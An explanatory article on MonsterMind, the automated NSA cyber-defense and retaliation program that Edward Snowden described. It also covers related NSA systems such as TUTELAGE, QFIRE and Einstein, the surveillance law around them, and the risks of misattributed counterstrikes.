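# MonsterMind: the automated NSA cyber-defense and retaliation program described by Edward Snowden

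## What Snowden said and how the government answered

MonsterMind is the code name of an alleged cyber-defense program at the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the program would detect a cyberattack from abroad, block it, and then strike back at the apparent source with no human involved. The journalist James Bamford made the claim public in a Wired profile of Snowden on August 13, 2014. The NSA declined to discuss it. No document naming the program has become public, so the evidence for it is still almost entirely Snowden's word, as Bamford reported it.

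The NSA is a military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks. Snowden worked at its center in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator and then, for about a month in spring 2013, as an analyst at the Threat Operations Center, which monitors networks in real time and handles cyber defense. That chronology comes from *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a long and mostly hostile essay on the intelligence blog Electrospaces. People at the Threat Operations Center would have had reason to talk about a program like MonsterMind. In May 2013 Snowden flew to Hong Kong, where he gave journalists a large archive of secret files. He then took refuge in Russia.

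Bamford had written about the NSA for decades. He told PBS News Hour that he had served in a Navy unit attached to the agency in Hawaii during the Vietnam War. He said he later testified to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, about the agency's eavesdropping on Americans. He spent three days with Snowden in Moscow.

### The claim

According to an Associated Press story published in The Christian Science Monitor as *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that indicate a known or suspected attack. A known pattern is called a signature, which is a piece of code or a traffic pattern that marks a particular tool or attack. A suspected attack is harder to catch because the software has no signature to match and has to look for abnormal traffic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’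 Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers*, the algorithms would work on a communication's metadata, such as its source, destination, time and size, and not its content. The likely cases, according to Engadget's *Snowden* (2014), are attacks on banks, infrastructure or government systems by malicious software or by denial of service, which floods a server with traffic until it stops working.

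When the system found an attack, it would block it. In a Reuters story on NDTV, Snowden acknowledged that other programs already detect and block attacks automatically. Leaked NSA slides document one of them, TUTELAGE, at the boundary of US military networks.

Common Dreams (2014) identified the automatic counterstrike as the feature unique to MonsterMind. A counterstrike is an action against the computers an attack appears to come from, as opposed to blocking their traffic. The common term "active defense" blurs this distinction, since some people use it only for stopping an intrusion as it happens and others include striking back.

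None of the news reports specifies what the counterstrike would consist of beyond saying that the system would "fire back", "strike back" or "retaliate". Snowden told Bamford that people in the field use "computer network attack" to mean denying, degrading or destroying the functioning of a system. That could cover anything from flooding one server for ten minutes to erasing every disk in a company.

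Snowden came closest to answering in his own words in a filmed interview with Bamford for the television series NOVA, which PRI (2015) dates to June 30, 2014, six weeks before the Wired profile. PBS later published the transcript. Bamford asked whether the NSA or Cyber Command, the military's command for computer warfare, might automate its counterattacks, and whether that could start a war with the wrong country. Snowden replied, "I don't want to respond to the first part of your question". He then illustrated the danger with a hypothetical case in which a system detects what looks like an Iranian denial-of-service attack on a bank. Instead of harmlessly dropping the traffic at the firewall, the system launches its own denial-of-service attack on the source IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) to try to knock that machine offline.

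Snowden introduced this case with "Let's say" and never used the program's name on camera, so it shouldn't be read as a description of MonsterMind. His refusal to discuss the program on camera is only weak evidence against the claim. In the same interview, he also declined to discuss on camera what had cut Syria off from the internet in 2012, yet the Wired profile included his account that NSA hackers had accidentally disabled a major router. He seems to have been choosing what to say on film. As a result, nearly all of his direct quotations in the news reports are about what could go wrong, while the account of what the program does comes mostly in paraphrase.

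### Snowden's two objections

Snowden worried that the counterstrike would hit an innocent party. Attribution, or establishing which machine, person or government is behind an attack, is slow and uncertain. Attackers make it harder by spoofing, which means making an attack appear to come from somewhere else. Snowden said someone in China could pose as a Russian attacker, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. An attacker may also work through a botnet, a group of hacked computers whose owners are usually unaware of it. Snowden thought that hitting the wrong target could start a war.

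Snowden also objected that, to find the malicious traffic, the NSA would have to intercept virtually all private communications coming into the United States from overseas. He regarded this as a seizure without a warrant and a violation of the Fourth Amendment.

The two objections conflict more than the press coverage showed. Better tracing would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong machine, but it would require more surveillance. Snowden made the same point in June, saying that to follow an attack back through a chain of relay computers, an investigator must either hack each relay or already be watching every link. According to the Associated Press story, a House technology subcommittee reached a similar view in 2010, when it called tracing every interaction "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional".

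Sean Sullivan, a consultant at the security company F-Secure, told Infosecurity Magazine that he agreed with the point about botnets and also doubted that counterstrikes would be useful. He argued that they work only against an adversary with something to lose, and that North Korea has little on the internet to hit. He thought the government would do more good by spending a fraction of the money on finding and fixing software flaws.

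Snowden also gave MonsterMind as a reason for leaking, though accounts vary on how much it mattered. The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) calls it the "final straw" and reports that he learned of it during a briefing on the NSA's huge data storage center at Bluffdale, Utah. Common Dreams lists it as one of three things that made him decide to leak, along with the Syrian outage and the Utah center.

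The second version fits the dates better. The *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* dates the apparent start of his preparations to August 2012 and his first message to the columnist Glenn Greenwald to December 1 of that year. The news reports do not give the date of the briefing. If it took place during his final job in spring 2013, he had been trying to reach journalists for months, and MonsterMind can at most have confirmed a decision he was already acting on.

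### Planned, in development or running?

Press accounts disagree about whether the program existed, though most described it as a future system. The Associated Press wrote that the NSA had "planned" it and quoted Wired's description of it as "in the works". Reuters called it "developing", and Infosecurity Magazine described it as "still under development" and only "theoretically" able to retaliate. Engadget wrote that the NSA was building a system that "could" launch retaliations. It added that Snowden did not know much beyond the outline because he had left the agency more than a year before.

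Others described the program as if it were already running. Gwen Ifill, introducing Bamford on PBS News Hour, told viewers that the government "ran" it. The Daily Beast's *NSA Bot Can Start Cyberwar Automatically* (2014) says the NSA "has" it. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA’s MonsterMind Program* even places it on top of the data flowing into the Utah center.

The accounts that describe MonsterMind as already running seem less reliable. All these stories derive from a single magazine profile, so their reliability depends on how closely they follow it, not on how many outlets agree. The Associated Press quotes the profile's wording on whether the program was running. Ifill, the host, said "ran" only in her introduction and did not ask Bamford about MonsterMind in the conversation that followed, so he neither endorsed nor corrected the word. The Utah location may come from confusing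 where the program was with what Snowden was being briefed on when he heard of it. The Daily Beast also misreports the spoofing problem. It says MonsterMind launches its own attacks through computers in third countries, but Snowden was talking about attackers who do this to mislead the defender.

News reports also disagree, more importantly, about the source of the claim. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a story SecurityWeek ran as *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, attributed the news to "a leaked document" and noted that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked files. If a document described MonsterMind, the claim would rest on much more than Snowden's memory. But the Associated Press and Reuters both attributed it to interviews with Snowden, and no outlet has published such a document. The most likely explanation is that AFP conflated two facts, that Bamford had seen some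 documents and that Snowden had told him about MonsterMind.

The coverage supports, at most, the claim that MonsterMind was in development as of spring 2013, when Snowden last had access to NSA systems. By the time he spoke, he was in no position to know whether the NSA had finished it, dropped it or made it part of something else.

### The NSA's answer

The NSA declined to comment on the specifics of the Wired profile. Its spokeswoman, Vanee Vines, instead told the Associated Press that if Snowden wanted to discuss his activities, he should do so with the Department of Justice, and that he "needs to return to the United States to face the charges against him." Prosecutors had charged him under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 30 years in prison. Wired had already asked about MonsterMind and received no comment, and Vines did not address the program when Reuters contacted her.

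This answer is very little evidence of whether the program existed, because intelligence agencies routinely refuse to discuss secret programs, real or not.

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, made a slightly more informative remark in March 2014, five months before the profile. He told a conference at Georgetown University that the NSA and Cyber Command would probably not see an attack on Wall Street. "We have no capability there," he said (quoted in The Intercept, 2015). Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile with a working system that watches all traffic entering the country to protect banks and other targets, but it is consistent with a system still being planned. However, Alexander was not answering a question about MonsterMind, and a director's public statements about the limits of his agency's surveillance are not the best evidence of its actual capabilities.

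### Since 2014

No official appears to have confirmed or denied the program in the years since. In September 2016 the House intelligence committee published a three-page summary of a secret 36-page report, which Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) quotes as calling Snowden "a serial fabricator and exaggerator". Barton Gellman, who had led the Washington Post's reporting on the files, answered that the committee's work was "one-sided" and "contemptuous of fact". The charge is a reason for care with claims that rest on Snowden's word alone, as those about MonsterMind do, but it doesn't establish whether his account of the program is true.

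Snowden seems to have stopped discussing MonsterMind. The NOVA transcript came out in January 2015 but records the conversation of the previous June. His memoir, *Permanent Record*, was published in September 2019. The *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* goes through the NSA chapters closely without mentioning MonsterMind, and criticizes the book for leaving out almost everything the press had disclosed. It also finds nothing concrete in the book that could have triggered his decision to leak, which is odd if MonsterMind was really what finally prompted it.

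In a passage from his memoir quoted in the review, Snowden recalls finding descriptions of capabilities in NSA files with no indication whether each was "an active program or an aspirational desire". He was writing about his searches in general, but if he met MonsterMind in the same way, as a name or a few lines in a briefing, he may never have known how far along it was.

The leaked files have not settled the matter either. The Electrospaces post *New details from the Snowden files found by the Libroot collective* (2026) puts the number of published documents at about 1,200 and summarizes seven rounds of findings by Libroot, an anonymous group that searches them for overlooked details. None of those findings concerns MonsterMind. This is only weak evidence against the program, since the published documents are probably a small part of what Snowden took. US officials put the total at 1.7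 million, but he told Wired it was far fewer.

A 289-page briefing book that the NSA prepared for Barack Obama after the 2008 election comes closer. The agency declassified it, with heavy redactions, in 2016, and the same blog has gone through it. In the book, the NSA sets out a plan to build "real-time" capabilities for exploitation, defense and "attack-enabling" that would work together across its global network. The NSA therefore wanted to link defense and attack in real time several years before Snowden heard of MonsterMind. The passages the blog quotes do not mention a counterstrike without a human decision, the part of Snowden's claim that drew the most attention.

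## Detecting and blocking attacks automatically

TUTELAGE, the system at the edge of US military networks, was already detecting and blocking attacks automatically when Snowden worked at the NSA. If Snowden was right, MonsterMind would have done the same for the whole country, on traffic that belongs mostly to private people and companies.

### How software finds an attack

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the metadata, and a payload, which holds the content. A series of packets between two machines makes up a flow. Software can look for attacks in the headers, the payloads or both.

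Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze on how metadata could reveal an attack. Blaze said that a record of one flow reveals little, but that patterns across many flows can reveal more. If hundreds or thousands of flows start from one place and converge on one machine, that machine might be under attack. Software that works this way compares current traffic with a model of normal traffic, so it needs no prior knowledge of the attacker. Blaze added that a defender who has intelligence about an adversary's tools may be able to match particular patterns to particular tools, using them as signatures based on metadata rather than code.

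Signatures miss new attacks, and an attacker can often get past a signature by changing a few lines of code. Looking for unusual traffic flows can catch new attacks but also flags harmless events. If a bank tells all its customers to change their passwords on the same morning, the rush to its login page will look much like a denial-of-service attack.

Metadata also misses some attacks, because an email carrying a virus can produce the same kind of flow as any other email. News reports said MonsterMind's algorithms would analyze metadata. That is plausible for detecting denial-of-service attacks but less so for detecting malicious software, which the same reports said the program would stop. Either the program was narrower than the press described, or it would have inspected content as well. The NSA's documented system, TUTELAGE, did inspect content.

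### TUTELAGE

William Lynn (2010), then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in the Foreign Affairs article *Defending a New Domain* that the NSA had pioneered systems that "automatically deploy defenses to counter intrusions in real time". They scanned traffic where military networks meet the open internet and stopped malicious code before it got in. By then they covered every network in the military's ".mil" domain. Lynn favored automation for its speed, because milliseconds can matter and outsiders were probing US military and civilian networks thousands of times a day and scanning them millions of times.

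Lynn called this "active defense" and described the systems as "part sensor, part sentry, part sharpshooter". The mechanism he described only stops code at the boundary, although "sharpshooter" suggests a counterattack. His active defense also included hunting for intruders already inside the military's networks.

He did not name the system, but a year earlier *Obama Administration to Involve NSA in Defending Civilian Agency Networks* (Nakashima, 2009) had identified a classified NSA system called Tutelage that defended military networks and could either block an intrusion or watch it to assess the threat. The fullest account is the NSA's *TUTELAGE* (2015), a 30-slide deck that the agency's Threat Operations Center made in 2011 and Der Spiegel published in 2015. Snowden later worked at that center, so he very likely knew of the system.

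Before TUTELAGE, according to the slides, intrusions showed up in logs that analysts worked through by hand, and victims heard about them afterwards. The slides show this process on a timeline from Monday to Friday. TUTELAGE was meant to let the NSA learn about an adversary's tools through its own spying and have a countermeasure in place before the attack.

Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes an example of that spying from the political scientist Ben Buchanan. The NSA broke into the networks of a Chinese hacking operation it called BYZANTINE CANDOR and obtained source code, new tools and information about future targets. Network defenders could turn this into signatures that private security companies could not get. One official described the NSA's signature database to Nakashima as "the secret sauce".

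When an attack arrives, TUTELAGE handles it in four steps:

1. A sensor watches the traffic passively and raises an alert when it finds signs of malicious activity.
2. The decision logic, a set of programmed rules, requests more data, looks for connections with other events and determines whether to store the data. It then sends out tasks, and it can also alert the NSA's foreign intelligence collectors.
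3. An in-line packet processor carries out the response. The traffic passes through this device, so it can reroute, change, insert or delete packets in both directions.
4. The attacker's traffic gets the chosen treatment.

The simplest treatment is a block, which denies traffic entry or exit based on its addresses and ports (the numbers that identify which service a packet is for). Most of the others rely on deception. Interception makes an attack appear to succeed when it never reached its target. Substitution replaces content on the way in or out. Redirection sends traffic somewhere else, so an infected military computer trying to contact its controller might reach a safe server instead. TUTELAGE can also slow an attacker's connection without making the delay obvious, which gives the other treatments more time to work.

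Another response, sidelining, diverts traffic to an intermediate machine for closer inspection or quarantine. The slides list it under both current and future capabilities, so it is unclear how much of it worked in 2011.

On February 11, 2011, according to the slides, TUTELAGE was operating against 28 major threat categories with 794 "operational effects" across seven capabilities. The categories include code-named hacking groups, criminal malware such as Zeus and Conficker, and catch-alls such as "Email" and "Other". The slides do not define an operational effect, but it probably means a countermeasure set up and ready, since the table shows the system's "posture" on a single day and not its results over a period. The figures give an idea of how widely the NSA used the system, but not of how many attacks it stopped or how often it was wrong. Buchanan's summary, that the NSA used it to block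 28 categories of threat, is slightly too strong, because the seventh capability, alerting, does not block attacks.

### A block, step by step

The clearest example in the slides involves the Low Orbit Ion Cannon, a free program that the activist group Anonymous and others used for denial-of-service attacks. The program floods a server with packets, some of which carried the string "Sweet_dreams_from_AnonOPs". The Threat Operations Center wrote signatures for such strings. TUTELAGE looked for the string in arriving packets and, once a threshold was met, blocked the sending address. A screenshot from March 2011 shows TUTELAGE doing this during an attack on several Defense Department addresses. The blocked address could no longer reach any machine in the department.

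The slides do not give the threshold, but the rule needs one because someone might send the same string once by emailing a news story about Anonymous to a Pentagon press officer, while a machine taking part in the flood would send it repeatedly.

This kind of automatic block can cut off someone who did nothing, even when the signature is correct, because the rule acts on a source address. The packets in the screenshot use UDP, which lets the sender forge that address because the two machines do not first have to establish a connection. Many people may also share one address, for instance at a university. The harm from a block is limited to losing access to Defense Department machines.

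Other countermeasures were in place much longer before the attack came. In 2009, the NSA developed and deployed one against a technique used by BYZANTINE HADES, another code-named group. On October 21 and 22, 2010, the group sent a malicious PDF to four people, including the country's most senior military officer and the head of the Navy, and the countermeasure worked. In both attacks, the software applied rules that people had written. In another case in the slides, a Christmas phishing campaign, the center got Cyber Command's approval before acting against two malicious domains.

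TUTELAGE was less able to recognize unfamiliar attacks than the program Snowden described. The slides list real-time behavioral analysis, a component called POPQUIZ, as a future upgrade, along with a link to QUANTUM, the NSA's family of techniques for injecting traffic into other people's connections. A second NSA deck, *Net Defense from Encrypted Communications*, apparently from early 2012, leaves POPQUIZ out of a test planned for that June and includes it in the next one. The NSA was therefore still working on detecting attacks by their behavior about a year before Snowden left, which fits the reports that MonsterMind was still in development.

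TUTELAGE was also much narrower in scope, guarding only the military's own network boundary. Lynn wrote that the government had "only just begun to broach" whether it should use such defenses to protect civilian infrastructure. He thought policymakers should consider it, starting with networks such as those of defense contractors. A program like MonsterMind would have extended such defenses much further.

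### False alarms

Extending automatic defense to a whole country makes false alarms a much bigger problem, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system examines 1 billion connections a day and that 1,000 of them are attacks. If it catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless connections, it will raise 990 correct alarms and about 1 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

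In general, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of connections that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the system catches, and f is the share of harmless connections it flags. When p is very small, nearly everything depends on f. In the example, catching every attack would add just ten correct alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in a million would leave about 1,000 false alarms a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be real.

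A signature like the Anonymous string can get close to that because the phrase hardly ever appears in harmless traffic and the threshold removes most of the exceptions. A rule that flags unusual flows will usually do much worse. Expanding monitoring from the military's boundary to all traffic entering the country would probably also lower p, because ordinary browsing and email would far outnumber the attacks.

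The NSA had trouble with false alarms even when it used signatures. *Net Defense from Encrypted Communications* describes a project to decrypt intercepted traffic and run it through a detection tool called BLUESNORT. According to its status slide, the signatures "need further development to produce true hits vs. false positives", and someone from the Threat Operations Center was reviewing the hits to write new signatures. The system was still being tested, so this doesn't show that the signatures TUTELAGE used every day had the same problem. But the project still depended on a person to check the software's hits, a step that a fully automatic system would leave out.

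The same deck has a diagram of "dynamic defense" with stages for detecting, deciding and responding. The responses it lists are block, reroute and alter.

### Does scanning everything break the law?

Snowden objected to MonsterMind's detection method on privacy grounds. If the NSA must analyze all traffic flows to find the malicious ones, he argued in remarks carried by SecurityWeek, "that means we have to be intercepting all traffic flows".

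This is mostly right as a description of the engineering. A filter has to examine good packets to find the bad ones, and a system that looks for unusual flows has to learn what normal ones look like. It is harder to say whether this inspection is legal, because the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and it isn't obvious that a machine commits one when it checks a packet for a fraction of a second and then discards it.

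The Justice Department had already considered a version of this question for Einstein, a series of programs that protect the networks of civilian federal agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System to Protect Unclassified Computer Networks* (2009) describes the first two. Einstein 1 collected only header information, which analysts examined later. Einstein 2 made a temporary copy of all traffic to and from participating agencies, including content, and scanned it for signatures in near real time. When it found a match, it sent an alert and stored the associated packets, which could include whole emails, and it promptly deleted the rest of the copy.

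Einstein 2 could not block attacks. Einstein 3 was meant to block them using technology developed for TUTELAGE, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog Antifascist Calling (2009). Under the plan Nakashima described, telephone companies would route agencies' traffic through a monitoring box that used NSA data and hardware. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, compared ordinary detection to a policeman with a radar gun who phones ahead to a colleague, and Einstein 3 to a policeman who pulls a drunk driver off the road himself.

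The Office of Legal Counsel found Einstein 2 lawful. It argued that internet users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in addressing data, just as telephone users have none in the numbers they dial. For content, it relied on the consent of employees at participating agencies, who would have to click through a log-on banner or sign an agreement accepting that the government could monitor anything on its systems. In August 2009, under the new administration, the Office of Legal Counsel (2009) reaffirmed that the program complied with the Fourth Amendment. Nakashima reported that the reasoning also covered a private citizen's email to a government employee, even at a personal account, if the employee opened it at work.

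These are the government's opinions of its own program, and others were less certain. According to a Congressional Research Service report described in Benton's *DHS Network Monitoring*, Einstein could be an unreasonable search, though the government had strong arguments that it was not.

The consent argument would not apply to MonsterMind, because someone in Ohio who emails a cousin in Poland has not clicked through a government banner, and neither has the cousin. The argument about addressing data might apply if MonsterMind used only metadata, so Snowden's objection is strongest if the program would have read content. Blaze told Zetter that the scanning Snowden described sounded similar to Einstein 2 and 3, and Zetter noted that secretly extending such a system to all US networks, without public debate, would be a concern.

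### The 2012 memos

The government secretly extended its scanning beyond its own networks, although not as far as Snowden feared. Drawing on Snowden's files, *Hunting for Hackers, N.S.A. Secretly Expands Internet Spying at U.S. Border* (Savage, Angwin and colleagues, 2015) reported that two secret Justice Department memos, from May and July 2012, let the NSA search internet cables on American soil, without a warrant, for addresses and signatures linked to intrusions from abroad. Three years before the memos, according to Nakashima, Obama had said that the government's efforts to protect computer systems would not involve "monitoring private-sector networks or Internet traffic".

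The memos let the NSA look only for addresses and signatures it could tie to a foreign government. The agency soon complained that this left a "huge collection gap", because it often could not tell who was behind an intrusion. Different intruders use the same malware, and some hide their location or pretend to be someone else. These difficulties made Snowden distrust an automatic counterstrike, but the NSA cited them as a reason to collect more. It wanted to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees this kind of spying in secret, for permission to look for any "malicious cyberactivity", whoever was responsible. An internal newsletter called this one of Keith Alexander's "highest priorities". A former senior intelligence official told Savage and colleagues that the government never made the request.

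The memos therefore support part of Snowden's claim. By 2012 the NSA had permission to search Americans' cross-border traffic for signs of hacking, and an NSA document from that year describes a system for monitoring traffic at "chokepoints" where international communications enter and leave the country. A program like MonsterMind would have needed this kind of access. But the permission covered only known signatures tied to particular governments, not the analysis of every flow for anything unusual. Savage and colleagues describe surveillance and do not mention blocking.

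Officials defended the practice as necessary to protect Americans from increasingly aggressive foreign governments. Brian Hale, a spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence, said it "should come as no surprise" that the government gathers intelligence on foreign powers that try to penetrate US networks and steal private information. He said that targeting people overseas who hack on behalf of a foreign power is a lawful intelligence purpose.

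The defense is reasonable about the targets, but it omits the other data the NSA collects. When the NSA monitors files that a hacker steals from a company, it copies those files too. According to an internal document, hacker signatures "pull in a lot", and in 2010 an NSA lawyer suggested keeping such data out of the agency's main repository so that analysts working on other subjects could not search it. Savage and colleagues could not establish whether the NSA or the FBI had adopted any extra limits of this kind. Jonathan Mayer, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford who reviewed several of the documents, objected that the NSA was moving into law enforcement without any public discussion.

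### Section 702 in 2026

The searches approved in 2012 were part of the warrantless program that Congress authorized in 2008 under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The provision was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but existing court authorizations stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved the latest one in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says it expires on March 17, 2027.

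Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to put the renewal into the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The March court order is still secret, so the public doesn't know whether the NSA can still search for hacking signatures under it.

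If the authorization expires without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would make it hard to search for the signatures of unidentified hackers. Searches for known hackers might still be workable. In 2011, for example, the FBI obtained an order from the same court to target data flowing to or from specific internet addresses linked to certain governments.

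The main reform under debate would require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. It would apply after collection, so it would not address Snowden's objection to the interception itself.

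## Striking back at the wrong target

A mistaken block is usually easy to undo. If TUTELAGE cuts off an innocent university, someone at the Pentagon can delete the rule and restore the traffic. A counterstrike acts on a machine that belongs to someone else, often in another country, and the defender may be unable to repair the damage. Striking back also depends much more on attribution, because the system has to find the right machine, and ideally the person controlling it, while blocking only requires it to recognize harmful traffic, wherever it comes from.

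Zetter raised the possibility of a counterstrike that disabled only the malicious tools on a machine. Even that would mean breaking into the owner's computer and changing it without knowing what else the computer does. Zetter also gave the main argument for striking back, which is that an attacker can tweak the code to get past a block, so a counterstrike would do more than blocking to prevent the next attack.

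### The closest documented systems

NSA documents from 2011 describe plans to connect defense with offense. The NSA's TUTELAGE slides list, as a future capability, automatically alerting QUANTUM "to enable offensive action in adversary space". That action could be espionage rather than destruction. In another slide deck, the NSA (2015) describes using TUTELAGE to enable "active exploitation", the agency's term for breaking into computers to collect intelligence.

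A project called QFIRE comes closer to what Snowden described. *Getting Close to the Adversary*, an NSA slide deck dated June 3, 2011, describes its purpose as stopping threats in real time, "as close to the source as possible". The agency called this "forward-based defense" and treated it as the outermost of four layers, beyond the defenses on individual computers and at the network boundary. Sensors on foreign communications links would detect the target's traffic, software would choose a response, and a machine under NSA control would inject it into the target's connection.

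The possible responses included breaking the connection, corrupting a file transfer and taking control of the bots in a botnet. In October 2010, the NSA measured a delay of about 0.7 seconds from sensor to target in the existing version of this process, including 20 milliseconds for the software's decision. QFIRE was supposed to cut the delay by putting the sensor, the decision software and the injection equipment in or near the same place. Nobody can review a decision that takes 20 milliseconds, so any human judgment would have to come earlier, in choosing the targets and writing the rules.

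QFIRE still differs from MonsterMind in important ways. Most of the listed responses interfere with traffic without disabling the machine that sent it (taking over bots is the clearest exception). The slides also don't describe monitoring all traffic entering the United States, and they present QFIRE as a pilot under development.

The decision software in QFIRE was TURBINE, which the NSA also used to manage implants, programs it secretly installs on hacked computers. Computerworld, summarizing a report by The Intercept, wrote that TURBINE was supposed to control implants in groups so the network could grow to millions of them. An "expert system" would choose tools for each implant by preset rules, with little or no human input. The NSA wanted this automation because relying on human operators limited how far the network could expand. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA mimics criminals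 in bid to infect millions of computers, report says*, security executive Michael Sutton called the result "a federally funded botnet". Such a network could carry out counterstrikes, but software that manages implants does not necessarily decide whom to attack.

The military's research agency, DARPA, had its own five-year, $110 million program called Plan X. Zetter wrote that it sounded much like MonsterMind. Plan X aimed to map the whole internet and let the Pentagon launch attacks from pre-programmed scenarios. The Washington Post had reported that such a system could spot a threat and respond autonomously.

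DARPA's own announcement, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA's Plan X* (2012), described a more modest system. Software would write a "mission script" and run it through a "human-on-the-loop interface", in which a person supervises the software and can step in. The software would also estimate the likely damage from each plan. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon to bolster networks and cyberattack capabilities with 'Plan X'* (2012), the agency wanted technology for "weapon deployment" but would not pay anyone to create malware.

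DARPA's *What is the Plan X program?* says that the program is complete and that it "will not develop cyber offensive technologies or effects". This assurance is narrower than it sounds, because a platform for deploying weapons is part of an offensive system even if someone else makes the weapons.

The documents make Snowden's account more plausible, since the government was working on most of the necessary parts shortly before he heard of the program. But they don't prove that MonsterMind existed, or show that anyone combined those parts into a system that retaliated by itself.

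### The Russian hospital

In Snowden's example of an attacker in China posing as a Russian one, "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital", as The Christian Science Monitor quoted him. He did not explain how the hospital gets involved, but the simplest version goes like this:

1. An attacker in China breaks into a poorly protected server at a hospital in Russia.
2. The attacker uses that server to send malicious traffic to an American bank.
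3. The American system recognizes the traffic, blocks it and records the hospital's address as the source.
4. The system then disables the machine at that address.
5. The hospital loses whatever the server was doing, perhaps storing patient records. The attacker loses one hacked machine and switches to another.

The hospital's server did attack the bank, so tracing the packets more accurately would not have prevented the mistake. The system would have needed to identify who was controlling the server. In another version, the attacker forges the hospital's address on the packets, which can work for some kinds of denial-of-service attack, and the hospital's computers play no part.

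In both versions the attacker chooses the victim of the counterstrike. Someone who wanted to cause trouble between the United States and Russia could send a small attack that the American system was sure to block, and the automatic counterstrike would do most of the damage.

Matt Blaze, the cryptographer Zetter interviewed, said nobody would build such a system without knowing that attackers route their attacks through innocent people's computers, "because that's how pretty much all attacks work". He expected the system to look beyond those computers for the real origin, but he still thought hacking back was problematic.

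Blaze is probably right on both points. Designers could require more evidence than a source address, or limit counterstrikes to servers that analysts had already tied to a particular group. But waiting for a reliable identification would often sacrifice the speed that was the reason for automating the system, and limiting the targets would reduce the number of attacks it could answer.

Lynn, the deputy defense secretary who praised the NSA's automatic defenses in 2010, wrote in the same article that identifying an attacker "may take months, if identification is possible at all". He pointed out that attacks often come from hijacked servers in neutral countries and that responding could have unintended consequences. He concluded that deterrence would have to depend more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliating. Lynn supported acting within milliseconds to stop an attack but had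 little confidence in retaliation, even by people with time to deliberate.

### Three attacks that pointed the wrong way

In February 1998, intruders got into at least 11 US Defense Department systems while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified records, investigators traced the intruders through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Officials wondered whether Iraq was responsible, as about 2,000 Marines were on their way to the region.

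The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, took three weeks. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who guided them. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but "we didn't know for sure because there was an overseas element". The teenagers do not seem to have been trying to look Iraqi, but their route and the timing were enough to mislead people. The intrusions also touched computers at Harvard and Notre Dame, so a system that struck back at the last machine in the chain could have hit an Emirati internet provider or an American university.

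Twenty years later, attackers planted false evidence. On February 9, 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer deleted data from thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found clues pointing to several culprits. One part of the code erased files in much the same way as a tool from Lazarus, a group associated with North Korea. Other parts resembled tools from the groups APT3 and APT10. Some of these clues were weak because the code was public and anyone could have copied it.

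The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, the "Rich header", of the components that went into each program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported on its blog Securelist that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one from a Lazarus program. But the header was for a program built with an old toolset, Visual Studio 6, while the code referred to a file that did not exist when that toolset was current. The researchers worked out that the attackers had used Visual Studio 2010 and copied the header from Lazarus. They also found a version of the malware with a genuine header, apparently compiled soon after the attack by someone who forgot to add the fake one.

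Thirty-two months after the opening ceremony, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of Russian military intelligence officers for this and other attacks. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers said the attempt to blame North Korea had failed.

It failed because people distrusted the evidence. Kaspersky's researchers found the matching header four days after the attack, but it "seemed too good to be true" and they held off on blaming anyone. A program that attributes attacks by matching signatures would tend to treat an exact match as its best evidence. Designers could add a check for forged headers, but they would have to think of that trick before an attacker used it.

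The third case involves Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described two tools Turla was using, Neuron and Nautilus. The NSA (2019), in a joint publication with the British agency, later reported that the tools were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and taken data, including the code needed to build versions of tools such as Neuron. It had also used Iranian command servers to send its own malware to victims. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was using their tools.

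If an automatic system had struck the command server behind one of these intrusions, it would have hit Iranian hackers in response to a Russian operation. The hackers were not innocent bystanders, as a hospital would be, but Iran could reasonably have seen the strike as unprovoked. However, Turla was spying rather than trying to disable anything, so a system built to answer destructive attacks might not have reacted.

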